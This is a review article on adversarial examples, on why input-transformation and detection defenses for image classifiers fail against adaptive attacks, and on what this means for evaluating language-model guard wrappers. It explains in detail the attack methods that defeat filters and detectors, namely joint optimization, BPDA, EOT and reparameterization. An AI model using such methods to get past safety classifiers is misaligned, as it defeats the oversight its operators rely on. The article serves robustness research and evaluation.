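# Why input-transformation defenses keep falling to adaptive attacks, and what guard wrappers should learn

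## Adversarial examples and the filters placed in front of models

An input-transformation defense protects a machine learning model by changing each input before the model processes it. Researchers built most of these defenses for image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "panda" or "truck" to a picture. An attacker can make a classifier fail by adding a faint, carefully computed pattern to the picture, which the defense is meant to destroy. Since 2016 researchers have tried to do this with JPEG compression, denoising networks and generative models. Most of these defenses did well in their developers' experiments but failed against attackers who knew how they worked.

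Companies now also place filters around large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A guard wrapper is a classifier or other filter that can block a user's input or the model's output. Like image defenses, guard wrappers have to withstand deliberate attempts to get past them, so a test without such attempts is a poor measure of how well they work.

### Small changes, wrong answers

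Szegedy and colleagues named manipulated inputs "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that they could change a neural network's prediction at will by altering a picture imperceptibly. Pictures made to fool one network also tended to fool others, even those with a different number of layers or different training data. This property, called transferability, lets an attacker prepare pictures on their own network and then use them against someone else's. The weakness remains after a decade of work. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still opens with the standard illustration of two identical-looking pictures of a panda, one that a network labels correctly and one that it labels wrongly.

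Given a classifier f and a natural picture x with correct label y, an adversarial example is a picture x′ = x + δ for which f(x′) ≠ y and the perturbation δ is no larger than a limit ε. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that a change this small should leave the true label as it was, so any new answer from the classifier is an error. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a panda with a photograph of a truck, and "truck" would be the right answer. An attacker may seek any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack).

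The size of δ depends on how it is measured. A digital color picture is a list of numbers, usually three per pixel, each from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. Under an l-infinity limit of 8/255, the attacker may raise or lower every color value by up to 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the range. The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an l2 limit applies to all the changes taken together. A picture in CIFAR-10, a common test collection of small color images, has 32 × 32 pixels and so 3,072 values. An l2 limit of 0.5 allows the attacker to change one of those values by half its range, or all of them by a little over 2/255 each.

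Neither measure matches human vision exactly, and real attackers need not stay within limits set by either. Carlini and colleagues still defend the limits, arguing that a model that cannot withstand small perturbations will almost certainly fail in the real world, even though one that can may still fail there.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses simple arithmetic to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every value by ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, shifts the sum by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. Each value changes only slightly, but the shift grows with the number of values, and pictures have thousands of them. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out because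 it raises some terms of the sum and lowers others. A classifier can therefore cope well with noisy pictures and still fail on a perturbation that looks just like noise.

A neural network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but its gradient still gives the direction in which to move each pixel value. The loss L(x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on picture x with label y. An attacker raises the loss by changing the picture, without touching the weights that training adjusted to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in one step, moving every pixel value by ε according to the sign of its gradient.

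Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps, and after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, it became the usual starting point for attacks under an l-infinity limit. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, moves each value a small distance α in the direction that raises the loss, pulls any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the edge of the permitted range, and repeats. In symbols, with Π for the pulling back (the "projection"):

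xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))]

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. But they tested networks with useful gradients, and a defense can make gradients useless to an attacker without removing any adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this effect in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and worked around it with BPDA and EOT, two techniques that recover a usable gradient from a defense that is non-differentiable or random.

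### Changing, rejecting, checking

Athalye and colleagues write a classifier behind an input transformation as f(g(x)), where g is the transformation. It should leave a clean picture x nearly unchanged, so that f still recognizes the panda, and remove δ from an adversarial one. If g uses a generative model to replace the picture with a similar, clean-looking one, researchers call this purification. In either case, the attacker must find a small δ for which f(g(x + δ)) ≠ y.

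That task is more similar to the old one than it looks, since f(g(x)) is itself a classifier. Meng and Chen (2017) conceded in *MagNet* that an attacker who knows their defense's parameters can treat the defense and the classifier as one composite classifier and attack that. They added that adversarial examples for the composite must exist as long as it makes mistakes that a human would not.

A detector leaves the input unchanged and decides whether to accept it. If it accepts, the system returns f(x); otherwise the system returns nothing. MagNet combined detection with transformation. Its detectors rejected images that were far from normal ones, and a "reformer" network moved the remaining images closer to normal before classification. To beat a detector, the attacker needs an input that f mislabels and the detector accepts, but a single search can still find one. Carlini and Wagner (2017),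 in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, merged a ten-label classifier and a detector into a single function with eleven labels, the extra one meaning "adversarial", and ran their ordinary attack against it.

An output filter checks the model's answer before releasing it. This has limited use for an image classifier, because the label "truck" gives no hint that the picture showed a panda. With a language model, the filter can often recognize a harmful answer from its text alone.

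Guard wrappers are detectors and output filters. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early open example from Meta, a 7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to label conversations "safe" or "unsafe" and to list the categories of harm involved. It classifies user prompts and model responses as separate tasks. The prompt classifier is a detector in the sense above, and the response classifier is an output filter. Neither rewrites anything, so the scheme contains no g. Some language-model defenses do alter the input, for instance by random preprocessing, but a guard wrapper only passes or blocks text.

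Moving from images to text also removes ε, the limit on how much an attacker may change the input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that an image attack is interesting only if the picture still shows what it showed before, whereas a harmful answer is harmful whatever input produced it. Researchers therefore let the attacker of a language model write anything. But text is made of discrete units that can't be adjusted smoothly, so gradient search works much less well on it. Attackers of guard wrappers therefore have more possible attacks to search through and weaker automatic tools for doing so, which makes a failed attack harder to interpret.

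### What the attacker knows

A threat model states what an attacker is assumed to want, what they know, what they can change and what resources they have. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data, and NIST also includes knowledge of the defense. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send queries and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the design of a network but not its weights.

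Papers use these labels inconsistently. Meng and Chen used "black-box" for an attacker who knew the classifier but not MagNet's parameters, whereas *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) called the same attacker "grey-box". Black-box access also varies. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who receive a language model's probabilities with each reply from those who receive only the text. Athalye and colleagues recommend dropping the labels and listing what the attacker has: architecture, weights, training algorithm, training data, the random choices made at test time, and the kind of query access.

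Assumptions about the attacker can greatly change a model's measured accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' best network classified 46% of pictures correctly under their strongest white-box attack, and the same network classified more than 64% correctly when the attacker had no direct access to it.

Security engineers have long followed Kerckhoffs's principle, from an 1883 work on cryptography, which holds that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The designer may keep a key secret but should not rely on hiding the method. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and set two conditions for any secret that a defense depends on. The defender must be able to replace it easily after a leak, and an attacker must not be able to work it out through queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed random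 vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

The same reasoning applies to computing power. Athalye and colleagues observe that a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defense may rest on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but they do not count a day of computation on a GPU cluster as that kind of difficulty.

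### What a test can establish

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a system still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. The strongest attack should be chosen separately for each image. If one attack fools the system on half of the images and another fools it on the other half, each alone leaves an accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who can use both reduces it to zero. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) lists it as the "fooling rate".

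Attacks on language models are hard to score. Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and Rando and colleagues describe both false positives and false negatives in these judgments. Many judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is useless. A defense can also get a nearly perfect score just because its output filter resembles the judge.

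A system that blocks everything would also have an attack success rate of zero, so evaluating a guard wrapper also requires its refusal rate, the share of ordinary traffic it blocks. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries for a system that monitors inputs and outputs. A stricter threshold generally stops more attacks but also more innocent users, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

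None of the measures of robustness can rule out a better attack than those already tried, though one working attack is enough to refute a claim of security. Carlini and colleagues therefore call robustness a "negative goal", and they warn that attacks often fail because the person running them made a correctable mistake. Random sampling doesn't solve the problem, because if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of showing a failure, yet an attacker who searches for the failing case may find it quickly. Proofs would settle the matter, but NIST notes that widely used machine learning algorithms have no general security proofs comparable to those in cryptography. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, which may be much lower.

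Testing a defense against attacks gives an upper bound on its robustness, and how tight that bound is depends on the attacks. A static test runs a fixed collection of old attacks, unchanged, against a new defense. An adaptive attack is designed after the defender has finalized the defense, and it exploits knowledge of that design within the limits of the threat model. If the defender then repairs the defense, the evaluator needs a new adaptive attack, because rerunning the old one is now a static test.

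Carlini and Wagner showed that a detector can catch almost every adversarial example made without regard to it and still fail against an attack designed to evade it. They rebuilt a detector by Gong and colleagues for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and first attacked the classifier as if no detector existed. The detector caught 98% of the resulting images. They then attacked the classifier and the same, unchanged detector together and succeeded every time, with perturbations only slightly larger than the unprotected classifier required (an average l2 size of 2.31, against 2.05).

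Adaptive attacks have bypassed more than 50 defenses published at leading machine learning venues, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) warned early that work on language models risked repeating the same faulty evaluations. Nasr and colleagues later tested 12 defenses for language models with adaptive attacks and large computing budgets, and recruited more than 500 people for a separate attack competition. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the developers of most had reported rates near zero. Such outside tests may become rarer, since *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* expects the cost of running large models to deter many of the researchers who would once have run them.

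Do the people who build and test guard wrappers repeat the errors that made input transformations look strong? If so, what can they learn from the image defenses about how much protection their wrappers really give?

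## 2014 to 2017: compression, denoising and detection as defenses

Filtering was an attractive defense because adversarial perturbations look like faint static to people, and engineers had long had filters that remove static from pictures. A filter could also be placed in front of any classifier without changing the classifier.

Two arguments supported the idea. First, static changes abruptly from pixel to pixel, so much of it consists of high spatial frequencies. People hardly notice these, and image compression discards many of them. Second, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) reasoned in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* that a format designed to discard what people cannot see should also discard a perturbation they cannot see.

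The other argument is geometric. Almost no random arrangement of pixels looks like a photograph, so natural images fill only a thin region, or "manifold", of the space of possible images. Training fits a classifier to that region but barely constrains its behavior elsewhere. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) hypothesized that adversarial examples lie outside the region. If so, moving each image back into the region would undo the attack.

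In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) tried denoising autoencoders, networks trained to turn a corrupted picture into a clean one, and found that these removed much of the adversarial noise. But when they attacked the autoencoder and the classifier together as a single network, the new adversarial examples needed even smaller perturbations than those made against the classifier alone.

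### JPEG

A JPEG encoder first converts the red, green and blue values into one brightness channel and two color channels. It usually shrinks the color channels, because people see color in less detail than brightness. It then cuts each channel into 8 × 8 pixel blocks and applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites each block's 64 pixel values as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern in the block, from uniform brightness to a fine checkerboard. The transform itself loses no information, since a decoder can reverse it.

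The loss comes with quantization. The encoder divides each coefficient F by a step size Q and rounds the result to a whole number, and the decoder multiplies by Q again:

F′ = Q · round(F / Q)

Q is larger for high frequencies and grows as the user lowers the quality setting. This rounding was meant to remove the perturbation. It does so when the attacker ignores the rounding, but an attacker who accounts for it can choose a perturbation that it enlarges. Suppose Q is 40. A perturbation that raises a coefficient from 3 to 15 disappears, because both values round to 0. But if the same perturbation raises a coefficient from 15 to 27, the decoder returns 40 instead of 0, so a change of 12 becomes a change of 40.

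The early studies tested JPEG compression only against perturbations computed without taking it into account. Dziugaite and colleagues used the validation images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, to attack a network called OverFeat with the one-step gradient-sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. They then compressed the perturbed images at JPEG quality 75 and classified them again. The attacker knew the network's weights but did not include JPEG compression when computing the perturbation.

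Das and colleagues also computed their attacks on the original, unprotected network, and added a more elaborate defense. They retrained the network on images compressed at each of nine quality levels, which they called "vaccinating" it, and had each of the nine resulting networks classify the picture at all nine levels. The label with the most of the 81 votes became the output. They tested on CIFAR-10 and a collection of German traffic signs, using the one-step method and DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

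| Study and data | Attack | Accuracy without attack | Under attack | Under attack, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and colleagues, ImageNet | One-step, 1/255 | 58% | 23% | 48% |
| | One-step, 5/255 | 58% | 11% | 26% |
| | One-step, 10/255 | 58% | 9% | 17% |
| Das and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | One-step, about 5/255 | 83% | 29% | 80% |
| | DeepFool | 83% | 27% | 83% |
| Das and colleagues, traffic signs | One-step, about 20/255 | 98% | 41% | 73% |
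| | DeepFool | 98% | 68% | 92% |

Dziugaite and colleagues called JPEG far from a solution because it recovered little accuracy against their largest perturbations, even though these were barely visible. As a control, they took the changes JPEG had made to each attacked picture, shuffled them among the pixels and added them back to the picture. Accuracy under the weakest attack fell from 23% to 7%, so JPEG's benefit depended on where it changed the picture, not just on disturbing it.

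DeepFool did poorly against the defense because it seeks the smallest possible perturbation. It stops just past the border between two labels, so a slight disturbance can push the picture back. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, had already found a similar weakness in iterative attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression disabled up to 80% or 90% of the images those attacks produced, while images from the cruder one-step method survived best. The strongest attacks on an undefended classifier could therefore be weak tests of a filter.

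Das and colleagues considered an attacker who learns of the defense and rebuilds the vaccinated networks. They attacked each network individually and found that most of the others still classified well, but they did not attack the vote as a whole. They suggested that if the scheme leaked, the defender could switch to other quality levels.

Compression still gives a little protection against attackers who don't account for it. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that JPEG compression at quality 90 slightly weakened attacks on detectors of AI-generated images. Heavier compression harmed the detectors more than it weakened the attacks.

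### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) used simpler filters. Bit-depth reduction rounds every color value to one of a few levels. To keep i bits, the filter multiplies a value between 0 and 1 by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds the result, and divides by the same number. With one bit, each pixel of a handwritten digit becomes black or white, and a change of 0.3 has no effect on a pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood, which removes isolated extreme pixels that rounding leaves in place.

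Xu and colleagues did not recommend using either filter alone. An attacker could submit a picture that looks uniformly grey, with every pixel at 0.49 or 0.51, and one-bit rounding would turn it into a black-and-white image of the attacker's choice. They instead built a detector that runs the classifier on the original picture and several squeezed versions. For each squeezed version, it adds up the absolute differences between the classifier's probabilities for that version and for the original, which gives a score from 0 to 2. The detector rejects the picture if the highest score exceeds a threshold, which they set to reject about 5% of ordinary pictures.

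Across eleven attacks, the best detectors caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, however, the detector caught only 21% of one-step attacks. A companion note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reported similar accuracy to the overall results against the strongest attacks then known. In all eleven attacks, the attacker had full access to the classifier but did not know about the squeezing. Xu and colleagues stated this and left robustness against adaptive attackers for further study, although they expected squeezing to make such attacks considerably harder.

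### MagNet

Meng and Chen built MagNet from autoencoders trained only on ordinary pictures, expecting them to reproduce ordinary pictures well and adversarial ones badly. One kind of detector measured the distance between a picture and its reproduction, and another compared the classifier's probabilities for the two. Strong perturbations left a large reconstruction error for the detectors to find, while weak ones were easier to remove with a separate component, the reformer, which was also an autoencoder.

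In the main tests, the attacker knew the classifier but not MagNet, so the attack was computed on the classifier alone. Against Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack, MagNet raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 93.7%, with rejected adversarial images counted as correct. When Meng and Chen let the attack use the reformer's parameters, every adversarial example fooled MagNet.

Meng and Chen responded by making MagNet's parameters unpredictable. They trained eight autoencoders and picked one at random for each test. Against a "grey-box" attacker, who knew everything except the parameters, they reported about 80% accuracy. The attack nearly always worked when MagNet picked the autoencoder the attacker had used, but accuracy was about 92% the other seven-eighths of the time, which gives about 81% overall. Meng and Chen noted that an attacker could try to fool all eight autoencoders at once, but they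 attacked only one at a time, and they removed the detectors because the attack software could handle only a single network.

### One search against classifier and detector

In the same month as MagNet, May 2017, Carlini and Wagner published their study of ten detection methods from seven papers. Their ordinary attack looks for a picture x′ that minimizes

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term keeps the change small. The second, ℓ, compares the classifier's raw score for the attacker's target label with its highest score for any other label, and stops falling once the target label leads by a chosen margin. The constant c balances the two terms, and the attacker tries different values of c to find the smallest change that works.

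To fool a detector as well, Carlini and Wagner built the eleven-label function G described earlier. For the ten real labels, G returns the classifier's own scores, Z(x). For the eleventh, "adversarial", it returns

G₁₁(x) = (D(x) + 1) · maxᵢ Z(x)ᵢ

D(x) is the detector's score, which is positive when the detector rejects the picture. The eleventh label's score is then the classifier's highest score multiplied by more than 1. Because that highest score is normally positive, the eleventh label wins. If the detector accepts the picture, the multiplier is less than 1 and the classifier's own answer wins. Any picture that G labels "truck" therefore passes the detector and fools the classifier. G has a usable gradient, so the ordinary attack can search for such a picture without changes.

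Metzen and colleagues' detector, which reads the classifier's inner layers, performed very differently depending on the attack. It caught 99% of simple attacks. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of examples from their own attack, made without regard to the detector, and also rejected 28% of natural pictures. The attack on G defeated it completely, and although the average perturbation rose from 0.169 to 0.227, it was still invisible.

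One of the ten methods was an input transformation that blurred each image by averaging over 3 × 3 pixels. It repaired 80% of the adversarial images made without taking the blur into account. But this averaging is equivalent to adding another layer to the neural network. When Carlini and Wagner included that layer in their attack, the perturbations did not need to be larger.

They also examined the idea that adversarial images differ intrinsically from natural ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found a clear statistical difference on MNIST, but it came from the edges of the pictures, which are black in nearly all natural MNIST digits and slightly brighter after an attack. The difference vanished on CIFAR-10. Another detector estimated how typical a picture was of its label, but on CIFAR-10 it rated the adversarial version more typical than the original 80% of the time.

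Only one method was hard to defeat. Feinman and colleagues ran the classifier many times with randomly chosen parts switched off, and rejected pictures on which the answers disagreed. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with their usual objective, G, and the detector still caught 60% of the attacks. An evaluator who stopped there would have reported a fairly good defense. They found that the objective was badly scaled, replaced it with one that averaged the loss over several fixed versions of the network, and succeeded 98% of the time on MNIST. The perturbations had to be much larger, about five times the usual size on CIFAR-10, where people still could not see them. Carlini and Wagner called randomization the most promising direction for future work.

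### Several weak defenses together

If each defense misses different attacks, a combination of them might miss very few. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea against an attacker who knew every component.

Warren He and colleagues began with feature squeezing. Its rounding step hinders gradient attacks because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero. They ran the search on the network without rounding and checked after each step whether the rounded picture was also misclassified, repeating this from several random starting points. The method wasn't guaranteed to succeed, but it worked for every MNIST picture they tried at one bit, the strongest setting. The average l2 perturbation rose from 1.38 to 3.86. Median smoothing gave no protection by this measure.

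The combined detector failed on every picture as well. On CIFAR-10, evading it took an average perturbation of 0.60, less than the 0.95 needed against bit-depth reduction alone. On average, the detector scored the adversarial pictures as less suspicious than the natural ones (0.168 versus 0.225). *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) later got past the same detector just by running existing attacks at stronger settings.

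He and colleagues also combined three independently designed detectors, rejecting a picture if any of them flagged it. They put the highest of the three detector scores into G and ran the usual attack. The average perturbation grew from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still imperceptible. They then attacked each detector separately and tested the resulting pictures on the others. Pictures made to evade Metzen and colleagues' detector also evaded the other two 51% and 92% of the time. Transfer between some detectors was weaker, as low as 18%, but the detectors shared too many weaknesses for combining them to help much.

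An attack on many models at once also broke MagNet. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (November 2017), Carlini and Wagner accepted Meng and Chen's condition that the attacker does not know the defense's parameters. They trained 32 autoencoders and searched for images that fooled the classifier behind all of them while passing all the detectors, which they made stricter than MagNet's to leave a safety margin. These images fooled the real MagNet 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10, where the average perturbation rose from 0.30 to 0.45. Hiding the parameters gave little protection, because anyone who knew the design could train a good enough substitute.

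In the same paper, Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a similar defense that cleaned pictures with a generative network. They only had to include that network in their loss function. Cleaning the adversarial pictures amplified the perturbation, increasing their average distance from the originals from 4.3 to 5.8.

MagNet failed even against some attacks that did not take it into account. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) showed that attacks computed on the undefended classifier could get past it by using a different measure of perturbation size.

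### Why the next papers came anyway

These warnings still left room for new proposals. Xu and colleagues had claimed success only against attackers unaware of the defense, so an adaptive attack did not contradict their figures. Adaptive testing was also laborious. Researchers could download the standard attacks, but for an adaptive attack they had to write a new loss function for each defense. Carlini and Wagner also had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they tested because the developers had released no code.

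The joint search also seemed to have a weakness, since it needs gradients. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) therefore argued in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* that a strong transformation should be random and non-differentiable. They dismissed median filtering because an attacker can compute gradients through it. They tested five transformations on ImageNet. Three were familiar (cropping and rescaling, bit-depth reduction, and JPEG compression), and they emphasized the other two.

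Total variance minimization keeps a random half of the pixels and reconstructs the rest. It looks for the image z that minimizes

‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖ + λ · TV(z)

M is a mask that selects the kept pixels, and TV(z), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. The first term keeps z close to the input at the kept pixels, and the second makes z smooth, so fine-grained perturbations tend to disappear. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from a database of a million 5 × 5 patches of clean photographs. For each part of the input, it finds the ten most similar patches and picks one at random. The output contains no pixel that the attacker changed, but the attacker still influences which patches the method picks.

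Guo and colleagues reported that their best defenses stopped 60% of strong grey-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box attacks. In the black-box tests, the attacker computed perturbations on an ordinary network, and the defender used a different one trained on transformed images. In the grey-box tests, the attacker had the weights of the defender's network but did not know that the defender transformed images before classifying them. This attacker knew less than Meng and Chen's grey-box attacker, who knew the design of the defense. When the attacker had the retrained network, accuracy with total variance minimization fell from 66% without an attack to 48% under Carlini and Wagner's attack, and accuracy with quilting fell from 70% to 31%.

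Guo and colleagues criticized earlier defenses for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, but every attack in their own experiments used the gradient of the classifier without the transformation. They had good reasons to think an attack on both together would be hard, but they left designing one to future work. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack within months.

Researchers continued to propose compression defenses in 2018. *Shield* (2018) again proposed vaccination with JPEG, and cited Athalye and colleagues' paper on obfuscated gradients. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) recommended the newer format, JPEG2000, because it suppresses high frequencies better. The paper reported success against the one-step gradient-sign method and its basic iterative version, both of which predate Dziugaite and colleagues' study of JPEG.

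## 2018: how obfuscated gradients were found and overcome

By the end of 2017, several groups were trying to stop gradient attacks with filters that an attacker could not compute a gradient through. Guo and colleagues saw this as an advantage over adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples but still lets an attacker compute gradients through the network.

Athalye and colleagues tested the idea on nine defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six completely and the other partly, under the threat model that each defense's developers had chosen.

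Researchers already used "gradient masking" for any classifier that gives an attacker no useful gradients, including networks that learn during training to mislead gradient-based attacks. Athalye and colleagues reserved "obfuscated gradients" for defenses whose design necessarily causes this, whether or not the designers intended it.

### How a defense spoils the gradient

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network, multiplies the slopes of all the operations from the loss back to the pixels, so one useless slope can ruin the whole gradient. Athalye and colleagues distinguished three causes of obfuscated gradients.

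Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. Rounding is the simplest case, because its slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the rounded value jumps. Picking the most similar patch from a database has the same effect. Numerical errors can also shatter a gradient, and so can an operation that is technically differentiable but whose slope doesn't point in a useful direction for the attack. For example, one detector in the study measured how far a picture lay from its nearest neighbors among clean pictures. An attacker can differentiate the distance to the current neighbors, but as the attack changes the picture, other pictures become the nearest ones, and the computed direction is then wrong.

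Stochastic gradients occur when a defense is randomized. If the defense resizes each picture at random, the gradient changes from run to run. An attacker who computes only one gradient has the right direction for one size, and the defense will probably pick a different size next time.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from loops. Some defenses clean an image by running a network repeatedly on its own output. To differentiate through the loop, the attacker has to treat every round as additional layers of one very deep network. If each of 200 layers multiplies the gradient by 0.9, it shrinks to less than a billionth of its original size, while a multiplier of 1.1 makes it grow by a factor of almost 200 million.

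Measuring the slope directly, by nudging a pixel and watching the output, does not solve this problem. Xiao and Zheng (2019), in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, illustrate why with a defense they deliberately built around such a loop. The loop searches for a low point in a very uneven landscape. A tiny nudge leaves it at the same low point, so the measured slope is zero, while a slightly larger nudge may send it to a different one, making the measured slope enormous.

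### BPDA: a stand-in for the backward pass

Suppose that g is the filter and f is the attacker's loss as a function of the picture that reaches the classifier. By the chain rule,

∇ₓ f(g(x)) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇f(g(x))

The last factor is the gradient at the filtered picture, which a white-box attacker can compute as usual. J(x) is the Jacobian of the filter, a table of how quickly each output pixel changes with each input pixel. For a rounding filter, every entry is zero, so the product is zero too.

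But because a filter leaves clean pictures almost unchanged, g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can pretend that g is the identity function, which returns its input as it is. The Jacobian of the identity is the identity matrix, which leaves

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(g(x))

The attacker filters the current picture with the real g, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, applies that gradient to the unfiltered picture, and repeats. This is the simplest form of Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Researchers had used the same trick since 2013, under the name "straight-through estimator", to train networks with discrete parts. In the general form, the attacker replaces any layer that lacks a useful gradient with a smooth function that resembles it, but only when computing gradients.

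A picture with two pixels is enough to show the method at work. Let the pixels be a = 0.52 and b = 0.48, let the defense round both to one decimal, and let the classifier compute the score

3a − 2b − 0.3

and answer "class A" if the score is positive. Rounding gives (0.5, 0.5) and a score of 0.2, so the answer is A. The true gradient is zero because a small change to either pixel disappears in the rounding. A plain gradient attack therefore never moves.

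BPDA ignores the rounding on the backward pass and uses the classifier's gradient, (3, −2). To lower the score, the attacker decreases a and increases b. A step of 0.08 gives (0.44, 0.56), which rounds to (0.4, 0.6). The score falls to −0.3, which flips the class.

The rounding did make the attack slightly harder. Without it, the original picture scores 0.30, and changing both pixels by ε lowers the score by 5ε, so any change just over 0.06 flips the class. With rounding, nothing happens until a falls below 0.45, which takes a change just over 0.07. Robustness improved by only 0.01, but a developer who had tried only the plain attack would have concluded that the classifier could not be fooled.

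The example also shows why the forward pass must use the real filter. An attacker who dropped the rounding could stop at a change of 0.061, because the unrounded score would be negative, but the defense would round the changed input back to (0.5, 0.5) and answer A. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in on both passes failed completely against one of the defenses they studied and was many times less effective against another.

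The approximation g(x) ≈ x is cruder than it looks, because two functions can have similar values and very different slopes. Rounding to one decimal never moves a pixel by more than 0.05, but its slope is 0 where the identity's is 1. The identity is accurate over larger changes. If the attacker raises a pixel by 0.3, its rounded value also rises by 0.3. Single steps are therefore inexact, and BPDA often needs more of them than an ordinary attack. BPDA can also fail, and Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, warned against treating it as a magic black box, because careless use often makes an attack weaker than it would be without BPDA.

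### EOT: averaging over the randomness

Against a randomized defense, the attacker looks for a picture that fools the classifier on average over the random draws. Let t be a transformation drawn at random from the set T that the defense uses. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

where E is the average over T and t₁ to tₖ are k random draws. At each step the attacker draws k new transformations, computes the gradient through each one, and moves the picture in the average direction. The attacker needs to know which transformations are possible and how likely each is, but never has to guess which one the defender will draw. If a transformation is non-differentiable as well as random, the attacker applies BPDA within each draw.

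The method, Expectation over Transformation, came from work on physical objects. Earlier adversarial pictures often stopped working when the camera angle or the light changed. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) included such changes in the search for an adversarial pattern. They simulated a toy turtle from many distances and angles, under varied lighting and with the color errors of a 3D printer, and adjusted its surface pattern so that, on average across these conditions, a classifier would label it a rifle. In 100 photographs of the printed turtle, the classifier labeled it a rifle in 82, something else incorrect in 16, and a turtle in 2.

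A defense that resizes pictures at random poses the same mathematical problem as a camera that changes position between shots, so the method carried over directly. It also worked beyond classification. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tested it on networks that label every pixel of a scene. Random transformations greatly weakened an ordinary iterative attack, but an attack that followed the average gradient did about as much damage as the ordinary attack did to an undefended network.

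### Reparameterization: searching where the filter does nothing

For defenses that run a loop, Athalye and colleagues offered a way to avoid differentiating through the loop at all. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the filter leaves alone:

g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

The attacker then searches over z instead of over pixels. For pictures produced by h, f(g(h(z))) equals f(h(z)), so the attacker can leave the loop out of the calculation. For example, if the filter replaces each picture with the nearest one that a certain generative model can produce, the attacker can use that model as h, because any picture the model produces is already its own nearest match. The gradient then passes through the generative model only once, rather than hundreds of times.

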